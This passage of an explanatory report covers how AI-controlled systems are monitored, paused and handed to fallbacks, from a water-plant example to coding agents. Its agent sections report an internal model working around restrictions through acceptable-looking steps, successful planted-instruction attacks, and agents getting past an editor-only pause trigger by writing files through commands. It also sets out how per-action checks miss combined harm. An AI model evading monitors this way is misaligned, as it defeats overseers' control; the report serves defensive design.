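A limit based on workload is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether the missed events are acceptable. If the harm from those events outweighs the cost of another reviewer, the hospital should hire one and keep the lower threshold.

There is also evidence that people stop responding to alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable patient monitors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 found positive ones. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* surveyed doctors about ordinary prescription warnings and found that 55 percent dismissed alerts without reading them. Removing about 13,000 such alerts a month had no significant effect on what the doctors prescribed,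 so those alerts had probably had little effect.

More accurate alarms may create a different problem, which is that staff accept them automatically because they are usually right. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* raises this concern about AI alerts, but the junior doctors in that study had used only conventional alerts, so it remains a hypothesis.

People who approve an AI agent's actions can tire in a similar way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6 percent blocked it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company was promoting that check,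 and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects, but neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. The programmer Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant approvals, but points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still get through.

If attention falls this much, reviewers can find more faults under a stricter threshold. Suppose they recognize 5 percent of real faults when overloaded and 17 percent when fresh. In the example of a million sessions, they would find about 5 of the 95 faults among 10,000 alarms, but about 15 of the 86 among 600. Both results are poor, so the operator would do better to improve the review itself.

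### Using several thresholds

An operator doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and interrupting the system. Milder responses cost less and avoid part of the harm, so they are worthwhile at lower beliefs. To find each threshold, the operator divides the extra cost of the next response by the extra harm it avoids. With invented figures for the water plant, this gives:

| Response | Cost in units | Harm avoided if the fault is real | Use when the belief exceeds |
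|---|---|---|---|
| Log in more detail | 0.02 | 2 | 1% |
| Alert staff, who take a hand sample | 0.2 | 8 | 3% |
| Restrict the dose to a narrow range | 1 | 16 | 10% |
| Interrupt with a controlled hand-over | 2 | 20 | 25% |

For a hand-over, the calculation is (2 − 1)/(20 − 16), or 25 percent. The one-time rule gave 10 percent because the only alternative it considered was doing nothing. An abrupt halt does not appear in the table because it avoids no more harm than a hand-over and costs five times as much. It is a last resort for when the hand-over fails.

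Shortly after an inspection, one odd reading raises the belief to 1.2 percent, and the monitor starts to log in more detail. A second raises it to 13.5 percent, and staff restrict the dose. If the third reading is also odd, it leads to a hand-over. If it is normal, the belief falls to 6 percent and a hand sample is enough. Under the graded plan, staff therefore wait for the third reading before any hand-over, in line with the long-run comparison, but limit the possible harm in the meantime.

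The hand sample also supplies new evidence, which may make the later steps unnecessary. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar middle range in medicine, where the probability of disease leads a doctor to order a test. Below that range the doctor does nothing, and above it the doctor treats the patient.

Graded alarms help reduce alarm fatigue if only the urgent ones interrupt people. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes hospital warnings that range from a score on a dashboard, to a list of patients to visit, to a pop-up that staff must acknowledge before continuing. The dashboard score interrupts nobody, but staff may overlook it.

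Anthropic's coding agent also responds in stages. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a person. The first limit is meant to detect sudden problems, and the second those that build up slowly among permitted actions.

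The graded plan needs two more settings to work in practice. If staff lift a restriction as soon as the belief falls below 10 percent, the next odd reading may bring the restriction back, so they should wait for a lower level, such as 3 percent. Each alert also needs a time limit. If nobody at the water plant has answered by the next reading, the monitor should restrict the dose automatically.

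## Keeping the service running during an inspection

When the monitor at the hypothetical water plant triggers a hand-over, something other than the AI controller has to dose the chlorine until the inspection ends. A simpler controller can take over, or a duplicate can carry on alone. Staff can also examine a copy while the original keeps working, or do the controller's job themselves. Each arrangement reduces the harm of a stop, but the operator needs to check beforehand how it could fail.

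### What a fallback controller has to do

Control engineers use the term Simplex architecture, or run-time assurance, for a complex controller combined with a monitor and a simpler fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the two controllers don't need equivalent functions. The fallback can therefore do the job less well than the AI system. At the water plant, a fixed dose only has to keep the chlorine level within safe limits until the inspection ends.

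Aviation has a standard for this design, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents the design as a way to accept complex functions that manufacturers have struggled to certify by traditional methods. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the current edition, describe its main requirements in *ASTM F3269*. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Every operating point must also have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer has to add it or prohibit the complex function from operating there.

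The water plant's operator could easily overlook whether the fixed dose can treat floodwater. If it can't, the AI controller has no fallback during a flood, when its behaviour is least predictable. The operator then needs a second fixed dose for floods or an employee on site who can adjust the dose by hand.

The arrangement also makes updates easier. ASTM intends the standard to let manufacturers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety case depends on the parts around that function. The water plant could likewise keep its fallback when the vendor updates the AI controller.

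*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of verifying the fallback in advance, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks prevent collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes produce unsafe commands. But a small computer may not finish the checks before the next command is due.

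### When to hand over

Failure can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't crashed, but no brake can stop it in time. A monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback can still recover the system, which is a stricter test than whether the system is currently within its limits.

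The monitor must also allow for the time until its next check. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the car is 30 metres from a wall, it can still stop, but if the monitor checks every half-second, the car will be only 20 metres away at the next check, so the fallback has to brake now. The AI system may continue only if the fallback could recover from every state the system might reach before the next check.

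Suppose the water plant's chlorine level normally stays between 0.7 and 1.0 milligrams per litre and can fall by at most 0.1 an hour, whatever dose the AI controller sets (all figures are invented). After a hand-over, the fixed dose takes two hours to stop the fall, so staff must hand over before the level drops below 0.4 to keep it above the lower limit of 0.2. The next reading is 2.4 hours away and the level could fall by 0.24 in that time, so they should hand over at any reading below 0.64.

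*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a more cautious rule. Its monitor hands over to the fallback if the system could leave the safe region within two check periods. One period covers the time until the next check, and the other covers the time the fallback may need to give its first command, since the fallback also runs on a schedule. If the fixed dose at the water plant could start up to 2.4 hours after the decision, the threshold would be 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88, and staff would hand over on many ordinary days. With a reading every ten minutes and a fallback that starts within ten minutes, the threshold would fall to about 0.43. More frequent readings therefore let the AI controller run for longer without reducing safety.

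The rule depends on accurate measurements. If the chlorine sensor could read up to 0.2 too high, the operator has to raise the threshold from 0.64 to 0.84. Desai and colleagues assume that the programs estimating the system's state are trustworthy and accurate within known bounds. A hidden sensor fault violates that assumption, and it can cause errors in both the monitor and the fallback if they use the same sensor. A fixed dose has an advantage as a fallback because it doesn't depend on the chlorine reading.

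### Switching too late or too early

An experiment with a delivery robot shows that a calculated safety margin can easily be too small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) required the robot to stay within one metre of its path, as it would have to on a pavement. They reversed the main controller's steering, and a monitor that checked every 50 milliseconds had to switch to a fallback in time to keep the robot within that limit. In a simulation that used the same simplified equations as their safety calculation, looking one check ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs.

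On the real robot, a look-ahead of one check failed in every configuration, and the robot strayed up to 11.4 metres from its path. A look-ahead of ten checks worked with either of two fallbacks alone, but when the monitor could switch between them, the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. Only a look-ahead of 15 checks, or 0.75 seconds, worked in every configuration, keeping the robot within 0.69 metres of its path. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. A designer should therefore test the margin on the real machine by deliberately introducing faults, even if a proof shows that a smaller margin is enough.

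The monitor interrupts sooner and more often when the margin is larger or the estimate of the recoverable states is too pessimistic. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the recoverable states separately for different curves in the path and using only the results that applied to the stretch ahead. They also tested a neural network that had learned to steer from human driving. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 12 checks, the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the system would fail, but they show that a cautious rule doesn't have to interrupt constantly.

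The water plant could use the same idea, because chlorine generally decays more slowly in cold water. If the level could fall by at most 0.05 an hour in winter, the hand-over threshold would drop from 0.64 to 0.42.

People may disable a fallback that takes over too readily. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter aircraft, rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. To find out what pilots would accept, researchers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

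The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system doesn't start a recovery if a component it depends on has failed. A recovery with a faulty navigation unit, for example, might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An operator at the water plant should similarly make sure staff check the pump before the hand-over, because the fallback can't deliver the right dose if the pump is stuck.

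### Returning control after an inspection

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). This is safe if the fallback can cope indefinitely, but the operator loses the benefit of the AI system after the first alarm, even a false one.

Desai and colleagues return control to the AI system when the system as a whole is far enough inside the safe region that no command from the AI could take it outside within two check periods. The gap between the thresholds for taking control away and giving it back prevents repeated switching, but very short check periods narrow the gap and can make such switching more likely. Time limits serve the same purpose in the work of He and Schumann. In one example, NASA's runway-tracking aircraft may switch to its second network only if poor images have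 persisted for ten seconds and that network has not been active in the last twenty seconds.

These rules suit a system that has drifted into danger and needs to recover, but they don't suit an inspection. Once the fixed dose has brought the chlorine back to normal, the good readings show that the fixed dose works, not that the AI controller is sound. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish an unlatched switch, which returns control as soon as the danger has passed, from a latched one, which waits for a separate condition. A hand-over for inspection should be latched, with control returning to the AI controller only after someone has finished the test and approved its return.

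Phan and colleagues also propose retraining the neural network while it is in use, to make it less likely to repeat an unsafe command. That may improve safety, but it changes the network that an inspector wants to examine. The operator should save a checkpoint before any retraining starts.

### Voting with one channel out of service

Many safety systems have several channels that do the same job, so staff can inspect one while the others continue. Suppose the water plant installs three separate chlorine sensors. Each one trips, or signals danger, when the level is outside the limits. With two-out-of-three voting, the plant switches to fixed dosing if at least two have tripped.

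Let each sensor have a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 1 percent chance of tripping without cause, independently of the others. With p = 0.01, the chance that at least two sensors are wrong together is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent

When staff take one sensor out for inspection, they have to choose what the voting system receives in its place. If they set it to "tripped", one vote for danger is already in, and a trip by either remaining sensor causes a hand-over. If they bypass it, its vote never counts, and both remaining sensors have to trip. In either arrangement, one type of error requires both sensors to be wrong, with a chance of p², and the other requires only one, with a chance of 1 − (1 − p)²:

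| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of three, all in service | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| One set to "tripped", leaving one out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| One bypassed, leaving two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |

The plant should bypass the sensor rather than set it to "tripped", because false trips have many more chances to occur than missed dangers and so do more harm on average. If the sensor is set to "tripped" for a day and the system votes at each of ten readings, the chance of at least one false hand-over is about 18 percent. At 2 units of harm each, that comes to 0.36 units. If the sensor is bypassed instead and a dangerous level occurs once in 100 days, the chance that it occurs on the day of the inspection and the two remaining sensors fail to detect it is 0.02 percent. Even if missing it did 100 units of harm, the average would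 be 0.02 units. A nuclear plant may reasonably choose "tripped" because a missed danger could be catastrophic. In the Canadian reactor study, for example, a single signal from another channel was enough to shut the reactor down during a test.

Longer inspections also carry more risk. If staff bypass each of the three sensors for an hour a month, the average chance of missing a danger rises only from 0.030 to 0.038 percent. If they bypass each one for a day a month, it rises to 0.22 percent.

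### Why copies of one model fail together

All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose half of each sensor's 1 percent failure rate comes from causes that affect all three at once, such as dirt in a shared pipe. The chance of missing a danger with all three in service is then about 0.5 percent from shared causes and less than 0.01 percent from separate ones, which is about 17 times the figure for independent sensors. Inspection can also create a shared cause. If staff adjust all three sensors with the same faulty instrument, all three will give the same wrong reading.

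Three copies of one AI controller have the same weights, so they set almost the same dose when they receive the same readings. If the model sets the wrong dose when snow is melting, all three copies will vote for the wrong dose. Three copies are no better than one against this kind of error, and their agreement can make the dose look more trustworthy than it is. Copies do protect against a computer crash or a failed connection, and they let staff inspect one copy while another sets the dose.

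Connecting each copy to its own sensor protects against a bad sensor but not against a flaw in the model they share. Using different models can help if they have different weaknesses, as with NASA's two networks, one of which was less sensitive to dirt on the camera lens. But the studies of AI judges described earlier suggest that even different models share many errors, so an operator should measure how often the models fail on the same inputs before relying on their votes. A timer that gives a fixed dose is less capable than a second AI model but much less likely to share the first model's mistakes.

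### Inspecting a copy

An inspector who only needs to examine the AI controller, not repair it, may not have to take it out of service. If the vendor allows it, staff can save a checkpoint, load it onto another computer and experiment there while the original continues to dose the water. They can replay logged readings to the copy, try inputs that would be dangerous to give the working controller, and return to the checkpoint after each test. Saving the checkpoint may briefly pause the controller, which hardly matters at the plant but could matter in a moving car.

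A shadow system is a copy that receives live inputs alongside the original but controls nothing. Staff can use it to test an update on real water before the update affects what people drink. If the new version makes 300 decisions in a month and none is wrong, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent, provided that the decisions are independent. If the river stays calm all month, the decisions will be similar, and 300 of them will be much weaker evidence of a low error rate.

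The shadow controller's doses never reach the water, so it can look faulty even when it is sound. Suppose the live controller holds the level at 0.9, while the shadow has a target of 1.0 and raises its dose by 0.05 whenever a reading is too low. Every reading is then too low for the shadow, and after ten readings its dose has risen by 0.5. If it had controlled the pump, it might have stopped after two or three increases. Staff can avoid this problem by regularly resetting the shadow to the live controller's state and comparing one decision at a time.

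A copy also can't reproduce faults in the original's computer, such as an overheating chip or a loose cable. If a sensor is dirty, the copy receives the same false readings, so it will agree with the original about a dose that is wrong for the water. Without a checkpoint, a newly started copy may behave differently from the original. Agreement between the two therefore leaves several possible causes of bad water untested, but a disagreement is a good reason to take the original out of service.

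### Taking a snapshot of several computers

Copying a system is harder if it runs on several computers, because they can't all save their state at the same moment. Suppose two dosing stations share a daily allowance of 10 kilograms of chlorine. Station A has 6 kilograms left and station B has 4. A then transfers 2 kilograms of its allowance to B by message. If staff copy A before the transfer and B after it, the copies add up to 12 kilograms. If they copy A after it sends the message and B before it receives the message, the copies add up to 8. An inspector who sees either total could spend hours looking for a fault that the running system doesn't have.

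In 1985, the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method that avoids this without stopping the system. It works as follows:

1. One computer saves its state and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing connections.
2. When another computer receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends markers on all its outgoing connections.
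3. After saving its state, each computer records the messages arriving on each incoming connection until a marker arrives there. If the marker that prompted the save came on a connection, nothing is recorded for that connection.
4. The snapshot is complete when every computer has received a marker on every incoming connection. It consists of the saved states and the recorded messages.

Suppose A has just sent the 2 kilograms and B starts a snapshot before they arrive. B saves its allowance of 4 and sends a marker to A. A saves its remaining 4 and sends a marker back. The transfer reaches B before that marker, so B records it as a message in transit. The snapshot contains the correct total of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 kilograms.

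The method requires that messages on each connection arrive in the order they were sent and that none get lost. The snapshot may not match the system at any single instant, but it is a state the system could have passed through, because it never shows a message as received without also showing it as sent. An inspector can use it to look for problems that persist, such as two computers each waiting for the other. It is less useful for finding out what was happening at exactly 3 p.m.

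The method also covers only computers that take part. An internet weather service, for example, won't save its state at the water plant's request. Water flowing between stations is like a message in transit, but a marker can't record its chlorine level, so the inspector still needs sensors and hand samples to measure it.

### When a person is the fallback

ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot with an automatic fallback and a pilot who can take over if that isn't enough. They also note that flight tests of autonomous aircraft commonly rely on a safety pilot. He, Schumann and Yu's *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* describes fallbacks for an aircraft on a runway, ranging from estimating its position from its earlier movements to stopping and contacting a remote operator.

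A person can handle situations that nobody programmed a fallback for, but may be unable to respond in time. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona, as Hobbs and colleagues recount. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Warnings sounded in the cockpit, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here an automatic system was the fallback for a person, rather than the other way around. An unconscious pilot is an extreme case, but a remote operator who is busy with one vehicle also can't help another that needs it.

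The switching rule therefore has to allow for the time a person takes to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. If the water plant's on-call employee needs three hours to arrive at night and start the fixed dose, the hand-over threshold rises from 0.64 to 0.94 milligrams per litre. The level is often below that on a normal day, so the plant needs an automatic fallback at night. The employee can take over in the morning.

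A company also needs enough people. Suppose 1,000 driverless vehicles each ask for two minutes of help every ten hours. The average number of busy operators is

1,000 × 2/600 = 3.3

If each vehicle needs help every ten minutes instead, the number is 1,000 × 2/10 = 200. Only the frequency of requests has changed, not the vehicles or the time an operator takes.

Even on a normal day, three or four operators are too few, because requests sometimes come close together. If they arrive at random and their length varies around an average of two minutes, standard queueing formulas give these results:

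| Operators on duty | Vehicles that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 33% | 24 seconds |
| 6 | 15% | 7 seconds |
| 7 | 6% | 2 seconds |

Six operators can handle only three requests a minute, though they seem enough for this fleet. If conditions change so that each vehicle drives for just ten minutes before it needs help again, only about 30 vehicles will be driving at any time once the queue has built up. The other 970 will be standing still, most of them waiting for an answer. Waymo faced this kind of surge during the San Francisco blackout, when requests rose and answers slowed. A company that plans its staffing from the average day should therefore also calculate how many vehicles can safely stay where they are if nobody answers, and for how long.

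Inspections can also cause a surge in the need for staff. Suppose 100 water plants use the same controller and each inspection takes one person a day. If each plant has an inspection every 20 days and the dates are spread out, five people can cover them all. If the vendor then discovers a fault in its latest update, all 100 plants have to take the controller out of service on the same day. Setting the doses by hand would require at least 100 people. With an automatic fixed dose at every plant, the same five people could complete the inspections in 20 days, provided the fixed doses suit the water for that long.

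## Pausing an AI agent in the middle of a task

Unlike the dosing controller, an AI agent working through a software task can usually wait a few minutes without harming anyone. The greater danger is what it does before anyone pauses it. Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records to a new database overnight. It carries out 2,000 actions in five hours, or one every nine seconds (all figures about this agent are invented). The company can review the whole sequence of actions, called a trajectory, afterwards, check actions before they take effect, or have a monitor follow the trajectory and pause the agent when something looks wrong.

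### Reviewing a finished session

After-the-fact review examines recorded actions that have already taken effect. It doesn't slow the agent down, and the reviewer can see how the task turned out. In March 2026 OpenAI described using such reviews for the coding agents its employees use. A monitor based on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model read sessions after they ended and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The monitor had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought.

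The monitor covered 99.9 percent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups, which may matter more than their small share suggests because they are more likely to lack the usual safeguards. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others. As with the nuclear plant's failure records, this doesn't establish the miss rate, because it leaves out cases that both the monitor and the employees missed.

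The main weakness is delay. If the database agent makes a mistake at action 200, half an hour into the task, it carries out 1,800 more actions before the session ends. A person who receives the case 30 minutes after the session ends learns of the mistake five hours after it happened. That delay may be acceptable for a wrong line in a draft, but not for an email to every customer. OpenAI planned to move towards blocking actions before they run.

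### Checking every action first

A blocking check usually runs in the harness, the software that passes an agent's requests to its tools. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested a check that blocks an action if required information is missing, the agent can't confirm something the action depends on, or nobody has authorized the action.

Seven language models acted as agents in simulated personnel and server-management tasks, with and without the check. With the check, the agents stopped before 87.5 to 91 percent of 120 hazardous actions, compared with 51 to 80 percent without it. They also completed 18 to 22 of 24 authorized tasks with the check. Telling the agent to be careful worked much less predictably. GPT-4o completed 19 of the authorized tasks with no safety instructions, only one when told to pause in doubtful cases, and 22 with the check. But 24 tasks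 are few, and all the scenarios were variations on 24 originals, so the percentages could be quite different in real use.

Automatic checks are replacing human approval in some products. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its coding agent would use them by default on most plans, and in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that human review of every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, Anthropic deliberately withholds the results of the agent's tool calls from its check. This protects the check from malicious text in those results, but also prevents it from using them to judge whether an action makes sense.

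If each check takes 3 seconds, checking all 2,000 of the database agent's actions adds 100 minutes to a five-hour task. If a person has to approve every action and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals take nearly 17 hours.

### Pausing before irreversible actions

The company can save most of this time by checking only irreversible actions. If these make up 2 percent of all actions, the agent waits for 40 checks, which take 2 minutes in total. Even a person who spends 30 seconds on each check would need 20 minutes.

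Anthropic gives an example of an action its check should block. A user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a software project. The agent finds branches on a shared server and starts to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A short question beforehand is a minor interruption compared with losing a colleague's work.

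Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions between people and agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of the actions in that study, such as messages to outside recipients, had irreversible consequences. However, the share depends heavily on which actions the designer counts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people verify financial transactions, external messages and code execution before they affect real systems. Code execution could be a large part of a coding agent's task.

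*CASEL* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, allows approval requests for compensable and irreversible actions, but not for reading or for changes that the agent can reverse. An action is compensable if somebody can make up for its effects without restoring the original situation, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge.

Deciding whether an action is reversible is harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

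- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, already has the right to write that state back without help from anyone else.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of deleted customer records may meet the first condition, but it is of little use if nobody on duty has permission to restore them. Publishing a customer list fails the third condition even if the company has a perfect backup.

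Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes and put 115 of them, or 21.5 percent, in the least reversible. The share of agents' actions that fall in that class may differ, since an agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends. The labels are also drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new ratings matched only 75 and were stricter for 67. A designer should therefore treat a tool as irreversible until someone has examined it, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does with unrecognized tools.

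They also applied their rules to recorded test runs, including banking and travel tasks. The software would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 normal runs, or before about 22 percent of the agents' actions. At that rate, the checks on the database agent would take about 22 minutes instead of 2, which is still much less than 100 minutes. But a company that has a person decide each time would have to plan for about 435 requests a night.

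Saving a copy before an action can make the action reversible and the pause for approval unnecessary. In the recorded runs, however, this would have removed only one approval request from normal work, but 14 from runs in which someone had planted malicious instructions. A person who received those 14 requests might have noticed that something was wrong.

### Harm built from harmless steps

Checks that judge each action separately miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the database agent deletes an old backup, which seems harmless because the original records still exist. An hour later it overwrites the originals, which also seems harmless because the company keeps backups. Each action would have been reversible on its own, but together they destroy the records. Similarly, an agent that may refund up to 50 euros without approval can pay out 8,000 euros in 200 refunds of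 40 euros each.

A blocking check can catch some of these combinations if it takes earlier actions into account. *CASEL* keeps a running total of the estimated risk of the actions it has let through. Once a session has read data, the software by Waghmare and Sufi can require approval for any action that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The researchers compared this rule, which has memory, with a simpler one that triggers a request before every change but not before reading. In 29 recorded runs, planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The rule with memory would have paused the agent before that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler rule in 18. The rule with memory would have added only nine requests across the 1,209 normal runs. But it would have paused the agent in the 11 additional cases only because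 it treats retrieving a web page as a possible way to send data out, and the recordings can't show what an agent would have done after the pause.

Such rules cover only the combinations that someone has anticipated. A trajectory monitor, usually another language model, reads the whole sequence of actions and judges where it is leading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for an internal model that can work alone for long periods. During limited use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI suspended access, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false.

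To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It does not publish the number of replays or the rates of misses and false alarms. OpenAI developed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so the test is weaker evidence of how they handle new kinds of failure. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to reduce needless interruptions.

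A needless pause can cause a long delay when nobody is there to answer. If a false alarm pauses the database agent at 1 a.m. and the user sees the alert at 8 a.m., the agent loses seven hours, more than the whole task should take. The company could have someone on call, or let the agent continue with work it can safely reverse while it waits.

Reading the whole trajectory repeatedly also takes a lot of computation. If the monitor starts from the beginning after every 50 actions, it reads 50 actions, then 100, and so on up to 2,000. That is 41,000 actions in total, about 20 times the length of the trajectory. If it does this after every action, it reads about 1,000 times the length. A monitor that stores its earlier work can avoid much of this rereading, but if it keeps only a summary, it may lose details that matter later.

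For the database agent, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Delay without an alarm | What can take effect before anyone steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Review after the session | None | Everything after the mistake |
| 3-second check on every action | 100 minutes | Any mistake the check doesn't recognize |
| 3-second check on irreversible actions | 2 minutes | The same, and all actions classed as reversible |
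| Monitor that reads the trajectory every 50 actions | None | Up to 50 actions, plus those carried out while it reads |

The company can combine the last two options. Before each of the 40 irreversible actions, the harness waits until the monitor has read everything up to that point. If each wait lasts 20 seconds, the task takes about 13 minutes longer. The agent can still delete the backup, but the monitor has a chance to connect the two steps before the agent overwrites the originals. This only works if the harness classes overwriting customer records as irreversible.

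### Whether the pause comes in time

A pause before a certain kind of action works only if the harness recognizes the action, and research on coding agents shows that a harness can easily miss it. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) interrupt an agent just before it first changes a program's source code. In the runs they studied, agents typically reached this point after 60 percent of their actions. Until then, they mostly read files and ran tests. The harness blocks the edit, a second model writes a repair plan from the record so far, and the agent continues with its memory and files intact. The pause is meant to guide the agent, but an inspector could use the same mechanism.

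In *Before the First Edit?* (October 2026), Thupakula examined whether such guidance arrives before the first change. In the released data from *PAUSE*, the pause occurred in only 261 of the 500 runs that used Pi, one of several harnesses. In 136 of the other 239, the agent still changed an existing Python file. The trigger covered requests to the file editor, but agents can also change files through typed commands. In 90 of these runs, a request to the editor failed and the agent then issued a command that appeared to write to the same file. The data don't include the state of the files after each step, so Thupakula could confirm such a change in only seven runs.

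Thupakula also tested three triggers on 39 prepared actions, 24 of which changed source code. A trigger that covered only the editor fired before 3 of the 24 changes. One that also checked commands for certain words fired before 9. The third held every request, so it fired before all 24 changes but also interrupted the 15 actions that didn't change source code. He chose difficult actions on purpose, so these figures don't show how often a trigger would fail in ordinary work.

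In the study's largest-model test with live agents, 15 of 76 runs changed source code, short of the target of 20. In all 15, the guidance came before the first change. The agents made every first change through the editor, so the live runs did not test first changes made through typed commands. They also do not establish that the guidance improves the repairs.

A list of forbidden commands will probably always be incomplete, because an agent can write a small program that changes a file without using any of the listed words. Thupakula suggests restricting the command line until the guidance arrives, or blocking all writes outside the tools. The company with the database agent could similarly withhold write access to the customer records until the check is complete, so that the database will reject the change whichever command the agent uses.

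### What to do during a pause

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes six ways to interrupt an agent. For the database agent, they might work like this:

| Operation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition is met or a time limit expires | The harness confirms that the agent still has authority over the records |
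| Escalate | A person or a higher authority decides | A manager approves the deletion of the old database |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | It can copy records but no longer delete them |
| Modify | The system changes the action before it runs | A code number replaces a customer's name |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition, with a deadline for reconsidering | The copy starts once a backup is complete |
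| Rollback | The agent returns to a checkpoint, and the system tries to reverse what it has done since | The old records are put back after a faulty copy |

In Tallam's definition, a paused agent resumes when the condition is met or the time limit runs out. This avoids a long wait before a harmless action, but the lack of a response should not count as approval for an irreversible one. Tallam's deferral is safer for irreversible actions because an expired deadline leads to a new decision, often to escalate.

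A pause also has to preserve enough information for someone to make that decision. If the pause comes during planning, Tallam's design saves the plan, the information behind it and the chain of people and agents whose authority the agent is using. Just before an action, it saves the exact request, a token identifying that request and a checkpoint. After an action, it saves the tool's response and the agent's state before the agent uses that response, so an inspector can tell whether a later mistake came from the tool or the agent.

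When an agent pauses, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would also record the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the response and its outcome. Without this record, a justified pause can look the same as a crash. In their design, the paused agent asks the user a specific question, makes one limited check, or hands the task to a person with an account of what it has tried. A user can answer "Customer 812 appears twice. Which entry should I keep?" more easily than a general request for permission.

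Saving a full checkpoint before every action would use a lot of storage, especially for an agent with a long history. Tallam suggests saving only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. In Tallam's tests, the program that chooses between the operations took only a few millionths of a second, so nearly all the waiting would come from models and people. Tallam hasn't yet tested the complete design with a live agent.

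### Resuming without repeating or losing an action

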